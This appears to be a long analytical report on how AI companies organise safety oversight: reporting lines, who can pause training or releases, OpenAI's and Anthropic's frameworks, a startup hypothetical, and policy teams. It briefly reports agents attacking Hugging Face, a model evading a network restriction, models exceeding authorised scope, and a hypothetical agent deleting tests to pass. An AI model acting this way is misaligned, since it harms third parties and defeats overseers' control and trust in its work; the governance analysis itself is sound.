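The team's stated mission is to make severe unintended outcomes less likely while keeping agents effective and autonomous. This is a sensible goal for designers, since an agent that asks permission before every step is safe, but customers will turn the questions off. The goal is more awkward for assessors, because if they weigh safety against usefulness before they report, the executive who reads the report may never learn how large the risk was.

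In June 2026, before the July merger, OpenAI advertised for a technical lead for safety research with at least four years' experience in the field (*Technical Lead, Safety Research*). The lead would set research directions, identify risks in the company's models, propose ways to reduce them and build new methods into the models' core training. So at least some safety staff already worked on models during training, though the merger may have given them a more powerful boss or settled arguments between teams faster.

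Both jobs at OpenAI involve making a model safer and judging how safe it is. OpenAI does not mention any authority to delay a training run or a release in either listing.

### Earlier influence against a second opinion

The main argument for integration is that safety staff can influence a model while it is still easy to change. Chen made this argument for the merger, saying that safety work should have an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models, products and launches. In the coding-agent example, finding the fault in week four instead of week eight saves four weeks of training. Integrated staff can also learn how a fault arose. Someone who watched the agent learn to delete tests knows when the behavior started and what the scoring rewarded at the time, while a tester who receives the finished agent sees only that tests have disappeared.

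Another reason Chen gave his staff was that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, which made it harder for its teams to coordinate on safety. A shorter schedule does favor integration, because it may not leave a separate team the two weeks it needs for tests. But the faster pace is an odd reason to put safety under the research leadership, which has a large say in how fast the company trains models. An independent safety head could respond to the same problem by asking for a slower schedule.

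David Robinson's experience suggests that being close to the work does not guarantee influence over its pace. Robinson led safety transparency at OpenAI and resigned in autumn 2026. He had led the drafting of the company's current safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches, according to Globes' *בכיר נוסף עוזב את OpenAI ומזהיר* ("Another senior figure leaves OpenAI and warns"). Playtech's *Un lider OpenAI pleacă după 3 ani și jumătate* ("An OpenAI leader leaves after three and a half years"), citing Business Insider, reports him saying that he could have stayed and fought for bigger changes, but that he and his colleagues were so busy with the systems in front of them that they had little time for it.

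Robinson mostly blamed the company's culture, because he thought staff were too confident that they could fix problems as they arose. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. Both statements can be true, since a company may stop after an accident and still leave its safety staff no time to prevent the next one. An independent team with the same workload would have the same problem, so Robinson's account is better evidence for hiring more safety staff than for moving them to a separate team.

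The main argument for independence is that nobody should evaluate their own work, even though dishonesty isn't the usual problem. For example, an integrated team might collect 100 incidents in which an agent did something harmful, train the agent on 80 of them, and keep 20 for testing. If the agent then repeats its mistake in 2 of the 80 training cases and 5 of the 20 test cases, its failure rate is 2.5% on cases it has trained on and 25% on new ones, and customers will mostly give it new ones.

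The team now has a good reason to train on the remaining 20 incidents, since that would probably make the agent safer, but doing so would leave it without a fair test. The simplest protection is for someone outside the team to keep the 20 incidents and never let the trainers see them. That person must be able to refuse a request from the head of research, even the week before a launch.

A reporting line also determines who can fire the safety staff. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact with METR while the nonprofit investigated the Hugging Face attack. He says the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that the only reason he heard was how he had communicated with METR. He believes OpenAI fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor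 what its agents think. Balesni says the company told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking, which he denies. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) gives their accounts and the company's.

OpenAI's research leaders said that the three had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns. They also said the investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described, but they gave no details, so outsiders can't judge whether the dismissals were fair. The managers of safety and research made the decision and defended it publicly, and the three had helped to investigate those managers' models. Even if OpenAI was right about the breach, a safety researcher there now has reason to wonder who would decide a similar case.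 An independent reporting line wouldn't fully remove that worry, because a chief executive can fire people too. Requiring a board committee to approve dismissals of safety staff would reduce it more.

### Whether a company can have both

A company can have both early influence and a second opinion if it assigns these roles to different people. Most safety researchers can work inside the training process and help build the agent. A smaller group can answer to the chief executive or the board, keep the hidden tests and write its own assessment. To avoid the late discovery in the coding-agent example, this group needs access to saved copies of the model during training. It also needs enough computing power to run its tests without asking the head of research.

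A startup can do this with a small safety team. If a company of 50 has five safety staff, four can work with the capability researchers and one (2% of the workforce) can be the independent assessor. The assessor will understand the model less well than the other four and will depend on them for explanations, which is tolerable as long as they can't change the assessor's tests or edit the report. A company with only one safety employee would have to ask its board, another company or a nonprofit for the independent assessment.

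OpenAI has parts of such a system. Besides the teams under Glaese, it has a Safety and Security Committee, a Safety Advisory Group and a Mission Advisory Council. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports that the three dismissed researchers addressed their open letter to all of these and to board members. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has also joined the board, Globes reports. But committees and directors depend on what staff bring them. If nearly everyone who works on the models answers to the research leadership, a committee may hear about a problem only after that leadership has discussed it.

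In November 2026 OpenAI sought an outside opinion by letting staff from four safety and research organisations work as embedded assessors. Altman had promised "employee level" access, but the programme turned out to be narrower, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Head Topics' repost of a report by the US broadcaster NPR. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages.

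Apollo Research, one of the four, says that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts its assessors, they must involve the company before discussing anything of substance. An employee who is worried about a manager is unlikely to speak up under that rule. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for this kind of work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It has also given the assessors some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models, so they may learn a good deal about the models, but they will have a harder time finding out what worries the people who train them.

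## Who can delay a training run or a release

Under OpenAI's written rules, the chief executive makes the final decision on whether to delay a model. At Anthropic, the chief executive shares that decision with one designated officer. Safety staff supply evidence and advice, and the board may step in. Few startups have published rules on who decides.

### How a decision to stop works

A trigger, such as a test score or a planned release, leads the company to consider whether to stop a training run or release. Staff gather evidence about the model, an adviser or committee recommends what to do, and an executive decides. Anyone who disagrees may be able to appeal, and the company keeps some record of what it decided and why. Each of these steps can fail even if everyone is honest.

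Triggers fail when people can argue about whether a model has reached them. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) collects criticisms of early safety frameworks, including the complaint that developers defined their danger thresholds too loosely to trigger any action. For example, reasonable people could disagree about what OpenAI meant by "meaningfully improved assistance" with a weapon. OpenAI's 2025 threshold for biological and chemical weapons instead uses "meaningful counterfactual assistance", which is not much easier to measure.

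Weak testing can make a capable model look harmless. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and found that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. It thought it unlikely that it had badly underestimated its models, but an attacker would have used those techniques. Anthropic (2026) still lists the omission on its policy page, along with a round of tests that finished three days late.

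Advisers may soften a recommendation because they know the launch date, or because the executive they advise appointed them. The executive may also approve a safety argument without understanding it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that such approvals are becoming more likely as deadlines shorten and AI writes more of the supporting documents. They want decision-makers to show they can explain the argument, challenge it and predict how the system will behave, and to write down what they don't understand. They tried the method on a fictional robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent, but have not yet tested it with a real executive.

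An appeal is no use if it takes longer than the training run. Record-keeping can fail too, because companies mostly write reports about models they want to release. If a manager ignores a warning about an experimental run and nothing goes wrong, there may be no record of the warning.

### The written rules at Anthropic and OpenAI

The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but does not appear to have published a replacement by December.

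| Step | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A risk report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when a model is significantly more capable or risky than earlier ones | A planned release of a frontier model, a large advance in agents (even for internal use only), or a big change in how people can use an existing model |
| Evidence | Internal experts draft the report and colleagues criticise it | Staff run tests, then report on the model's capabilities and safeguards |
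| Recommendation | No standing committee | Safety Advisory Group |
| Decision | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate |
| Review by the board | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust learn of the decision afterwards, but must approve it in one special case | The board may reverse the decision |
| Record | A public report with redactions, and a full version for at least 200 employees | An internal record of the group's advice and reasoning, and public results for major releases |

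Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is responsible for carrying out the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. The officer approves relevant decisions about developing and deploying models, reviews major contracts, makes sure the safety work has enough resources and receives reports of violations. The policy does not specify who appoints the officer or who can dismiss them. In 2024 the company gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. Kaplan is hard to sideline because he co-founded the company, but as chief science officer he also has a stake in the research succeeding.

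Since a risk report needs approval from both the chief executive and the officer, either can presumably block it. Anthropic doesn't explain what happens if they disagree.

The timing of Anthropic's reports is a particular weakness for agents. The company has 30 days to publish an analysis after it decides that a model already in internal use poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones. By the time it publishes, the agent may have been working on the company's own code for a month or more. The officer, who has a general duty to approve decisions, could catch a problem sooner, but the policy doesn't require a team to pass a specific review before starting a training run.

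Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust normally receive the risk report after the executives have approved it. They must approve it too only when "marginal risk" plays a major role, meaning that Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by citing the risks other companies' models already pose. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, notes that the reports let Anthropic declare the whole industry's risk unacceptably high and still proceed. In that situation, requiring approval from the board and the Trust is probably the most valuable check in the policy.

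The members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic said in 2023 that they choose their successors and elect a growing share of its directors, eventually a majority. Large enough majorities of shareholders can change the arrangement without the Trust's consent. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* doubted that the Trust would be a meaningful check in practice. Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to demand an outside review of a risk report and to approve or reject the reviewers. It still can't directly stop an ordinary release, so its power depends mostly on the directors it elects.

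OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is a committee of company leaders from different departments. The CEO or a designee appoints its members and chair for one-year terms and decides whether to reappoint them, so a member who opposed several launches could lose the seat within a year without being fired. The group reviews the evidence and recommends a course of action. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, it "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'", and the company's leaders can decide without its recommendation.

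The board's Safety and Security Committee has more independence. It belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, so the directors presumably choose its members. OpenAI's documents differ on how much power it has. OpenAI's *Paris Summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025) says the committee can delay a release until it is satisfied about safety. The Preparedness Framework, published two months later, lets the committee review decisions and demand reports, but gives the power to reverse a decision to the full board. The difference would matter if the committee's few directors wanted a delay and the rest of the board didn't.

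Directors also have to be willing to use their powers. After OpenAI's board removed Altman in 2023, he returned within days, so a director may hesitate to overrule him about a launch.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board must approve them after consulting the Trust. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group advises on changes to the Preparedness Framework, and the chief executive decides. OpenAI's chief executive can therefore change the rules meant to constrain him, unless the board intervenes.

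### The pledge to pause that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's original policy, published in 2023, implied that the company would have to pause training temporarily if its models became more powerful faster than it could build the required safeguards. Version 2, published in 2024, kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. But Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 allowed temporary measures that reduced the risk to "acceptable levels" if a model suddenly needed stronger protections that the company couldn't put in place at once.

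Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February and replaced the general commitment with narrower ones. Anthropic now promises to delay development or deployment in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could replace the company's entire research staff at competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can argue strongly that the risk of catastrophe is contained. The promise ends if it loses its significant lead.
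- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise applies if a careless competitor is close behind, which seems the most likely situation. Nor do they apply to a model whose only dangerous skill is breaking into computers. Anthropic has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for misaligned systems with access to sensitive assets, and for automated research, but none specifically for cyberattacks.

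Anthropic justified the change by arguing that a careful company doesn't make the world safer by stopping alone if the others carry on. The companies with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and the careful one would no longer be able to do useful safety research. This is a serious argument, but every developer can make it about the others, and it is most tempting when competition is fierce. Anthropic also acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

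OpenAI has a similar exception with more conditions. It may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without them, but only if it says so publicly, stays more protective than that developer, and judges that the overall risk won't meaningfully increase.

Anthropic can still pause whenever it wants, and its policy has stated this explicitly since April 2026. The old commitment probably gave safety staff a stronger position, because they could point to a threshold that a model had crossed. Now, in most situations, they have to persuade the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer that a delay is worthwhile.

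### Magic's policy for a small company

Magic, a startup that set out to build an automated software engineer, published an *AGI Readiness Policy* in July 2024. It is one of the few documents in which a small agent company committed to a rule for when to stop.

The threshold was a score of 50% on LiveCodeBench, a public collection of programming problems, at the end of a training run. Magic also planned to use its own private tests. If a model passed the threshold, the engineers had to tell the company's leaders and board immediately, and Magic would test the model for dangerous abilities, such as conducting cyberattacks or helping to make biological weapons. If those tests weren't ready, Magic would halt further development until they were. A staff member would report to the board every quarter, and the board would have to approve any increase in the threshold.

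Basing the rule on a coding score is a good design for a company with few staff. Measuring the score takes little extra work, since the engineers would do it anyway, and a number is harder to dispute than a phrase like "meaningful assistance". But the company checked the score only at the end of a run, so the rule would not stop an agent from doing damage during training. Programming puzzles are also a rough measure of danger, and LiveCodeBench adds new problems over time, so a model's score depends on which problems the company uses. The policy left the decision to stop with the leaders and the board, and gave no safety officer the power to make it.

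It is unclear whether Magic's policy still applies. By early 2025 DeepSeek was reporting a score of about 66% for its R1 model, so a competitive coding model would have passed Magic's threshold long ago. Magic does not appear to have announced that one of its models passed the threshold, published the resulting tests, or replaced or withdrawn the policy.

### Who decided on the pauses of 2026

If a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, OpenAI's framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. A model at this level could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance.

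On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model it was preparing. It slowed development and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, "as required by the company's preparedness framework", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that level.

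Between these two announcements, OpenAI disclosed a wider pause. It had stopped reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the largest planned run stayed on hold while OpenAI tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

The framework probably caused the Astra slowdown, at least in part, but it is a weaker explanation for the two-week pause, which also covered other models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the company's new urgency about safeguards to the evidence about Astra and the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Yet the company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's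 *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Altman gave a broader reason, writing that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). He can apply that principle as he sees fit, while the framework's threshold depends on test results.

OpenAI's response also differed from the written rule, which required a halt. On 7 August the company described a slowdown. OpenAI could reasonably reply that it had not yet confirmed the Critical level, or that it had already specified the safeguards it needed. But in its 2025 framework, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, and it was still rewriting it on 18 August. Outsiders can't tell which standard Astra had to meet in the meantime.

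Under the framework, the decision to pause belonged to Altman or someone he designated. OpenAI does not appear to have published a recommendation by the Safety Advisory Group, or said whether the board's committee asked for the pause, approved it or heard about it afterwards. It's also unclear who decided that training could resume after two weeks. That decision is at least as important, since a pause that ends too early may achieve little.

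In September, OpenAI again stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, after a model in training got around a network restriction. This halt was a response to an incident rather than to a test score, and it lasted 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026) ("OpenAI reveals a loss-of-control scare"). The Preparedness Framework requires a review of safeguards, but not a halt, when there is evidence that they aren't working, so OpenAI seems to have done more than its own rule required.

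Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. That decision could have come from the written procedure, under which the Safety Advisory Group can find safeguards against a misaligned model inadequate and recommend against release. But OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, explains only that the company holds back such models when it needs more time to meet its safety standards, and does not identify who made the decision. The post also says the company's decisions about whether its protections are sufficient "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. This is vaguer than the framework, under which the group reviews every covered deployment.

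In mid-August, Anthropic said that a pause on its most capable models would not be necessary if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. On 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it disclosed that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. The statements are compatible because the pause covered particular activities, not whole models. Anthropic does not appear to have declared any model "highly capable", so neither of the policy's two promises to delay seems to have applied, and the pause was probably voluntary. Anthropic does not appear to have said whether the Responsible Scaling Officer ordered it.

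The pauses show that both companies are willing to stop some work when something has gone wrong or seems likely to soon. They are weaker evidence that safety staff can force a stop when the chief executive disagrees, because there is no public case from 2026 of them doing so.

### The three lines model in a company of 30

Large companies in other industries often divide responsibility for risk into three lines. The people who run a risky activity manage its everyday dangers. A separate group, such as a risk or compliance department, sets limits for the activity and checks that people follow them. Internal auditors examine both groups and report to the board. At an AI company, the three lines would be the researchers who train the agent, the safety staff who assess it, and an auditor who checks whether the assessments happened and whether anyone acted on them.

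Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic fully fits the model. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group oversees risk, but its members are company leaders who may also be responsible for the work under review. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer both approves decisions and oversees whether the company follows its policy. Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year, which is close to an audit, but it covers only whether the company followed its procedures, not whether releasing an AI model was sensible.

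A startup with 30 employees can copy some of this. Its engineers already take the risks, and one safety lead who reports to the chief executive can oversee those risks, though not follow every experiment. The startup can't afford an internal audit department, but paying an outsider for two days each quarter would be a small expense for a company that rents large numbers of AI chips. The outsider could pick a few training runs, read the safety lead's notes and ask what happened to each objection.

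A young startup would find the board harder to copy, because its own may consist of two founders and an investor. An auditor who reports to that board reports largely to the people whose decisions the audit examines. Adding one independent director would help more than forming a committee. Without an independent director, the auditor could send the report to all the investors, so that they at least learn about a risk to their money.

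### A hypothetical: training with internet access

Suppose a 30-person startup plans to begin a three-week training run on Monday. Its coding agent would have live internet access so that it can learn to read documentation and install software. On Thursday the safety lead objects that an agent rewarded for finishing tasks might attack a website or publish harmful code if that helped it finish them. The lead wants the agent to use a stored copy of the web pages it needs, which would take the engineers two weeks to build. OpenAI adopted a similar rule after the Hugging Face attack and now does its frontier training without live internet access.

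The startup pays $30,000 a day for its computing cluster. If it can't use the machines for anything else, a two-week delay will waste $420,000. The chief executive has also promised investors a demonstration in seven weeks. If training starts on Monday, the startup will have four weeks afterward to prepare the demonstration. The delay would leave two.

If a safety lead who reports to the head of research objects to a training run, they discuss the objection on Friday, and the head of research adds some monitoring software and decides to start the run on Monday. The safety lead could still go to the chief executive, but most people would let it go, because going would mean publicly questioning their manager's judgement over a risk that may never materialise. The chief executive may hear only that safety staff have "reviewed" the run.

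If the lead answers to the chief executive, both sides make their case on Friday. The chief executive has to weigh the demonstration against the risk of having to explain an attack on somebody else's website. They will probably compromise, for example by starting on Monday with access to 50 approved sites. This is better than open access, but an approved site that lets users upload files could still give the agent a way out. If the chief executive sides with research instead, the lead can appeal only to the board, which next meets in five weeks, two weeks after the run ends.

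If the safety lead reports to the board, the head of research can't suppress the lead's objection to a run, and the chief executive can't easily fire the lead for raising it. But directors are part-time and may know little about training agents. If none of them responds before the run is due to start, it goes ahead despite the objection.

Each version depends heavily on whether the run can start while the objection is unresolved. The startup could adopt a rule that a written objection from the safety lead holds a run for up to three working days. The chief executive would have to issue a written decision within that time and send a copy to an independent director. Idle machines would cost up to $90,000 per objection, or $150,000 if the hold spans a weekend. A lead who objected to everything would become expensive, but the director would notice, and would also notice if the chief executive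 overruled every objection.

Stopping a run that has already started needs a different process, because a meeting takes too long. IT之家 reports that OpenAI has built a system called Control Room that cuts off a model's further output within 35 seconds of an order. It works at the level of the computing infrastructure, so research teams don't each have to build their own off switch. The report doesn't identify who can give the order. At a startup, the safety lead and at least one on-call engineer should each be able to shut down the cluster without first asking the person who approved the run.

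## What policy staff do and whom they answer to

OpenAI uses "policy" in the job titles of employees who do very different work. Some write the rules that a model learns in training and answer to the research leadership, while others negotiate with legislators and answer to the company's chief lobbyist. OpenAI also had a team that studied how companies and governments should manage powerful AI, but broke it up in 2024.

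Staff who write the rules have the most direct effect on what an agent does. Those who deal with governments affect it slowly, through laws, contracts and government tests.

### Rules that end up in the model

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI was looking for someone to write its models' rules on chemistry and biology. OpenAI's *Model Policy Manager* describes the job as deciding how a model should respond when the same answer could help a vaccine researcher or an attacker. The manager sorts such requests into a taxonomy, a structured list of risks and cases. Researchers and engineers then use it in training data, tests and the systems that monitor a model in use.

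The same method works for agents. This invented example shows how a policy writer might divide the possible cases when a coding agent finds a password in a file while fixing a bug.

| Whose password it is | Rule | The agent fails the test if it | The monitor alerts staff to |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's, supplied for this task | Use it for this task only | Refuses, or uses it for something else | A login to an unrelated service |
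| The user's, for another service | Ask first | Logs in without asking | A login with no approval before it |
| Somebody else's | Don't use it, and tell the user | Logs in at all | Any login |

A mistake in the rules carries over into training, testing and monitoring. If the writer had put the second case under "use it", the agent would learn to log in without asking, the test would count the login as a pass, and the monitor would not flag it. Testers can catch an agent that breaks the rules, but they will probably miss a bad rule if they use the same document to define failure. Someone who didn't write the rules should therefore design at least a few of the tests.

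The Model Policy team belongs to Safety Systems, so since the July 2026 merger its staff have answered, through Saachi Jain, to the vice president of research and safety. OpenAI offered $207,000 to $295,000 plus equity for the post. The top of that range is well below the minimum for the Agent Safety researcher described earlier. The gap probably reflects how hard it is to hire people who can train large models, but those people may also be harder to overrule. The listing doesn't mention any power to delay a launch. The policy writer has influence earlier, when deciding which actions count as unsafe in tests.

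### Research on how to govern AI

Miles Brundage ran OpenAI's Policy Research team and later its AGI Readiness team, which worked on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI roughly means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, Brundage credits his teams with starting the company's external red teaming, in which outsiders try to make a model misbehave, and with driving its first several system cards, the safety reports that accompany a release.

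Both practices changed what happened before a launch, and OpenAI still publishes system cards. The teams' research on subjects such as AI agents and the regulation of frontier models did not affect launches directly, because a paper on governing agents affects an agent only if someone else turns it into a rule, a test or a law.

Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024. By then he was advising its executives and board, and he says he had already told them what he thought the company needed to do. Fortune (2024) reported that he said OpenAI had increasingly restricted what he could publish. His own post put it more mildly, saying that some limits were reasonable for a company and that he had helped write several versions of OpenAI's, but that they had become too much for him. He also wanted to be less biased and to work on questions that affect the whole industry. According to a report carried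 by NBC DFW, OpenAI said it fully supported his decision.

OpenAI then divided up his team. The economists went to the new chief economist, the remaining staff joined other teams, and some projects went to Mission Alignment, which OpenAI later closed too.

Rosie Campbell, who had worked closely with Brundage, left soon afterwards. She had joined in 2021 to set up safety rules for OpenAI's API, and later worked on tests for dangerous capabilities, the governance of agents and the possibility that AI systems are sentient. She told colleagues that, with Brundage gone and the team dissolved, she could no longer see a place for that kind of work inside OpenAI. She was also grateful that the company had supported the work for as long as it had.

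Campbell's account is evidence that at least some of the research stopped rather than moved to other teams. A reassigned researcher stays at the company but works for a manager who has other questions to answer. Her account doesn't show that OpenAI closed the team to silence it, and neither she nor Brundage made that accusation when they left.

Brundage thinks people outside the industry can do some policy research better, partly because readers rightly suspect a company's employees of favouring it. He thinks this is less often true of safety and security work. If he is right, the most serious loss from closing a policy team may be the adviser who can privately tell the board what the company isn't ready for.

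### Dealing with governments

OpenAI's Global Affairs department has hired for technical knowledge as well as political experience. Its listing for a *European AI Safety Policy Lead*, now closed, asked for three to five years of research and policy work on AI safety. Applicants had to be able to answer officials' questions by reading research papers or code, and to judge how proposed laws would affect OpenAI's products and research. The work included drafting policy documents, preparing executives for meetings with officials and representing the company in public.

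Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, heads the department. Curi (2026) reported in *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* that the department had hired three people for state policy. One had run Amazon's public policy work in New York, one had managed public policy at Meta, and the third had worked in cybersecurity for more than twenty years. The department covers more than safety. The policy agenda OpenAI (2026) published in June also includes jobs, deepfakes, the protection of young people, and the energy that AI infrastructure uses.

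Government relations staff rarely touch training data, but their work can still affect an agent, for instance through government tests. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) wrote in July that OpenAI was discussing a federal framework for testing models' cyber abilities, with standards and timelines, and that models were already undergoing tests before the framework was ready. Whoever negotiates those timelines may help determine when an agent reaches customers.

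OpenAI's agreements with the US Defense Department forbid using its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Zier, who leads OpenAI's national security initiatives, was previously deputy chief of staff to the secretary of defense. It is unclear whether she wrote any of the restrictions.

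A law can also require a company to describe its safety work, and staff must then do the work as described. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) appeared 13 days before the act, SB 53, took effect.

### Anthropic's testers and the policy department

Goldman (2025), in *Inside the Anthropic ‘Red Team’ tasked with breaking its AI models*, confirmed that Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, a technical safety team of about 15 researchers at the time, belonged to the policy division under co-founder Jack Clark. The team tests what Anthropic's models could do in areas such as cyberattacks and biology, and how well those models act on their own. Anthropic's other safety and security teams answered to its technical leaders. OpenAI and Google DeepMind keep their comparable teams closer to research.

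Clark called the placement "very intentional". He wanted the team's evidence to guide public debate as well as company decisions, and the team had an explicit duty to publicise its findings.

The team's work quickly affected Anthropic's models. Its tests led the company to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections as a precaution, with stronger security against theft of the model's weights and filters on questions about weapons. The testers were also more independent than most safety teams because they didn't report to the head of research. But they reported to the head of policy, who had his own interest in what they found.

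In March 2026 Anthropic moved the Frontier Red Team and its researchers on AI's social and economic effects into the new Anthropic Institute. The Institute had about 30 staff, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society*. Clark leads it with the new title of head of public benefit. He still held that title in August, when The Transcript Desk published an interview with him, *Anthropic's Co-Founder and Top Economist on Doing Research at the AI Frontier*. Sarah Heck took over public policy, including export controls and AI infrastructure.

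The testers still report to Clark, but he no longer runs Anthropic's lobbying, so they are more independent than before. They are still not fully independent, because Clark remains a co-founder and the Institute's job is to tell the world what Anthropic has learned.

### Advising the company and arguing its case

An employee who studies a company's risks and also speaks for it to lawmakers has to decide which risks to tell them about. Logan Graham, who leads the Frontier Red Team, testified before a panel of the US House of Representatives in December 2025. In his biography for the hearing, Graham (2025) described himself as responsible for "evaluating and enhancing" the advanced capabilities of AI models.

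The conflict can lead a company to play down a bad test result if it fears regulation, or to publicise one if it sells itself as the responsible choice. Jen Weedon, who researches red teaming at Columbia University, told Goldman that the team's place under policy probably gave Anthropic leverage in Washington and also showed how "security and safety talk doubles as strategy." Clark said he expected the team's work to lead to a far larger market for AI, though he called safety the main purpose. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has accused Anthropic's Dario Amodei of using fear to get rules that would hurt rivals. Amodei called the accusation "an outrageous lie".

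Outsiders can't easily tell which of these pressures is stronger. Clark said he trusted the team's tests because they had never been published, so no model could have learned the answers. Keeping tests unpublished is good practice, but it means legislators have to take the scores on trust when a company uses them to argue for a law.

Separating the two jobs completely would deprive legislators of first-hand knowledge of how agents fail. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI called for a rule requiring developers to promptly notify any organisation whose security their models break during development or testing (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). The rule would be inconvenient for OpenAI, and a lobbyist who thought AI risk begins at release would probably have left out development and testing.

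Technical knowledge can also help a company weaken a bill. Amodei told KQED that he had "mixed feelings" about California's SB 1047 because its precise tests might quickly become out of date. The objection is sensible because developers change their tests constantly. But a company that simply disliked testing requirements would make the same objection, and a legislator without technical staff couldn't tell which reason was behind it.

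Policy staff are also supposed to bring policymakers' views into the company. In the European listing, OpenAI's Global Affairs team promises to make sure policymakers' insights inform the company's work. Such conversations leave few public traces, so changes in the companies' positions on legislation are the best available test of whether those views have any influence.

### What the companies asked for in 2025 and 2026

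OpenAI began 2025 by trying to limit state regulation. In March, Lehane (2025) asked the White House for federal rules that would override state rules. In August, OpenAI (2025) urged California to treat developers as compliant with state requirements if they had a safety agreement with a federal agency or had signed a framework such as the European Union's code of practice. OpenAI had already signed the European code, so it would have qualified.

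By September 2026, Lehane was listing SB 53 among the laws OpenAI had supported. Curi writes that OpenAI influenced both SB 53 and New York's law. *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* (Stan, 2026) describes a company asking California to toughen a state law it once fought. A company can oppose a bill, help to change it and then support the result, but "supported" is a generous description of that history because it leaves out the opposition.

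In April 2026 OpenAI backed SB 3444, a bill in Illinois. According to Fortune (2026), under the bill developers of frontier models would not be liable for causing 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, even if the AI helped create a biological weapon. Such a rule mostly protects developers from lawsuits, and no technical finding about agents obviously supports it.

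OpenAI later supported stricter rules. It endorsed a different Illinois approach that required outside audits. This pleasantly surprised even Nathan Calvin, a critic at the advocacy group Encode, according to a Politico article in Encode's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (2026). In July, Lehane still warned states against "mission creep" into highly technical reviews. Eight weeks later he asked Congress for mandatory national safety rules and backed four California bills, one of which would designate independent organisations that can assess AI risks. He said OpenAI had reconsidered some of the bills because of the recent jump in capabilities. In October the company told California's governor that it supported requirements for effective shutdown controls and annual audits, Broadband Breakfast reports. The state's attorney general sued OpenAI over its testing practices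 the following month, and the company called the suit unfair.

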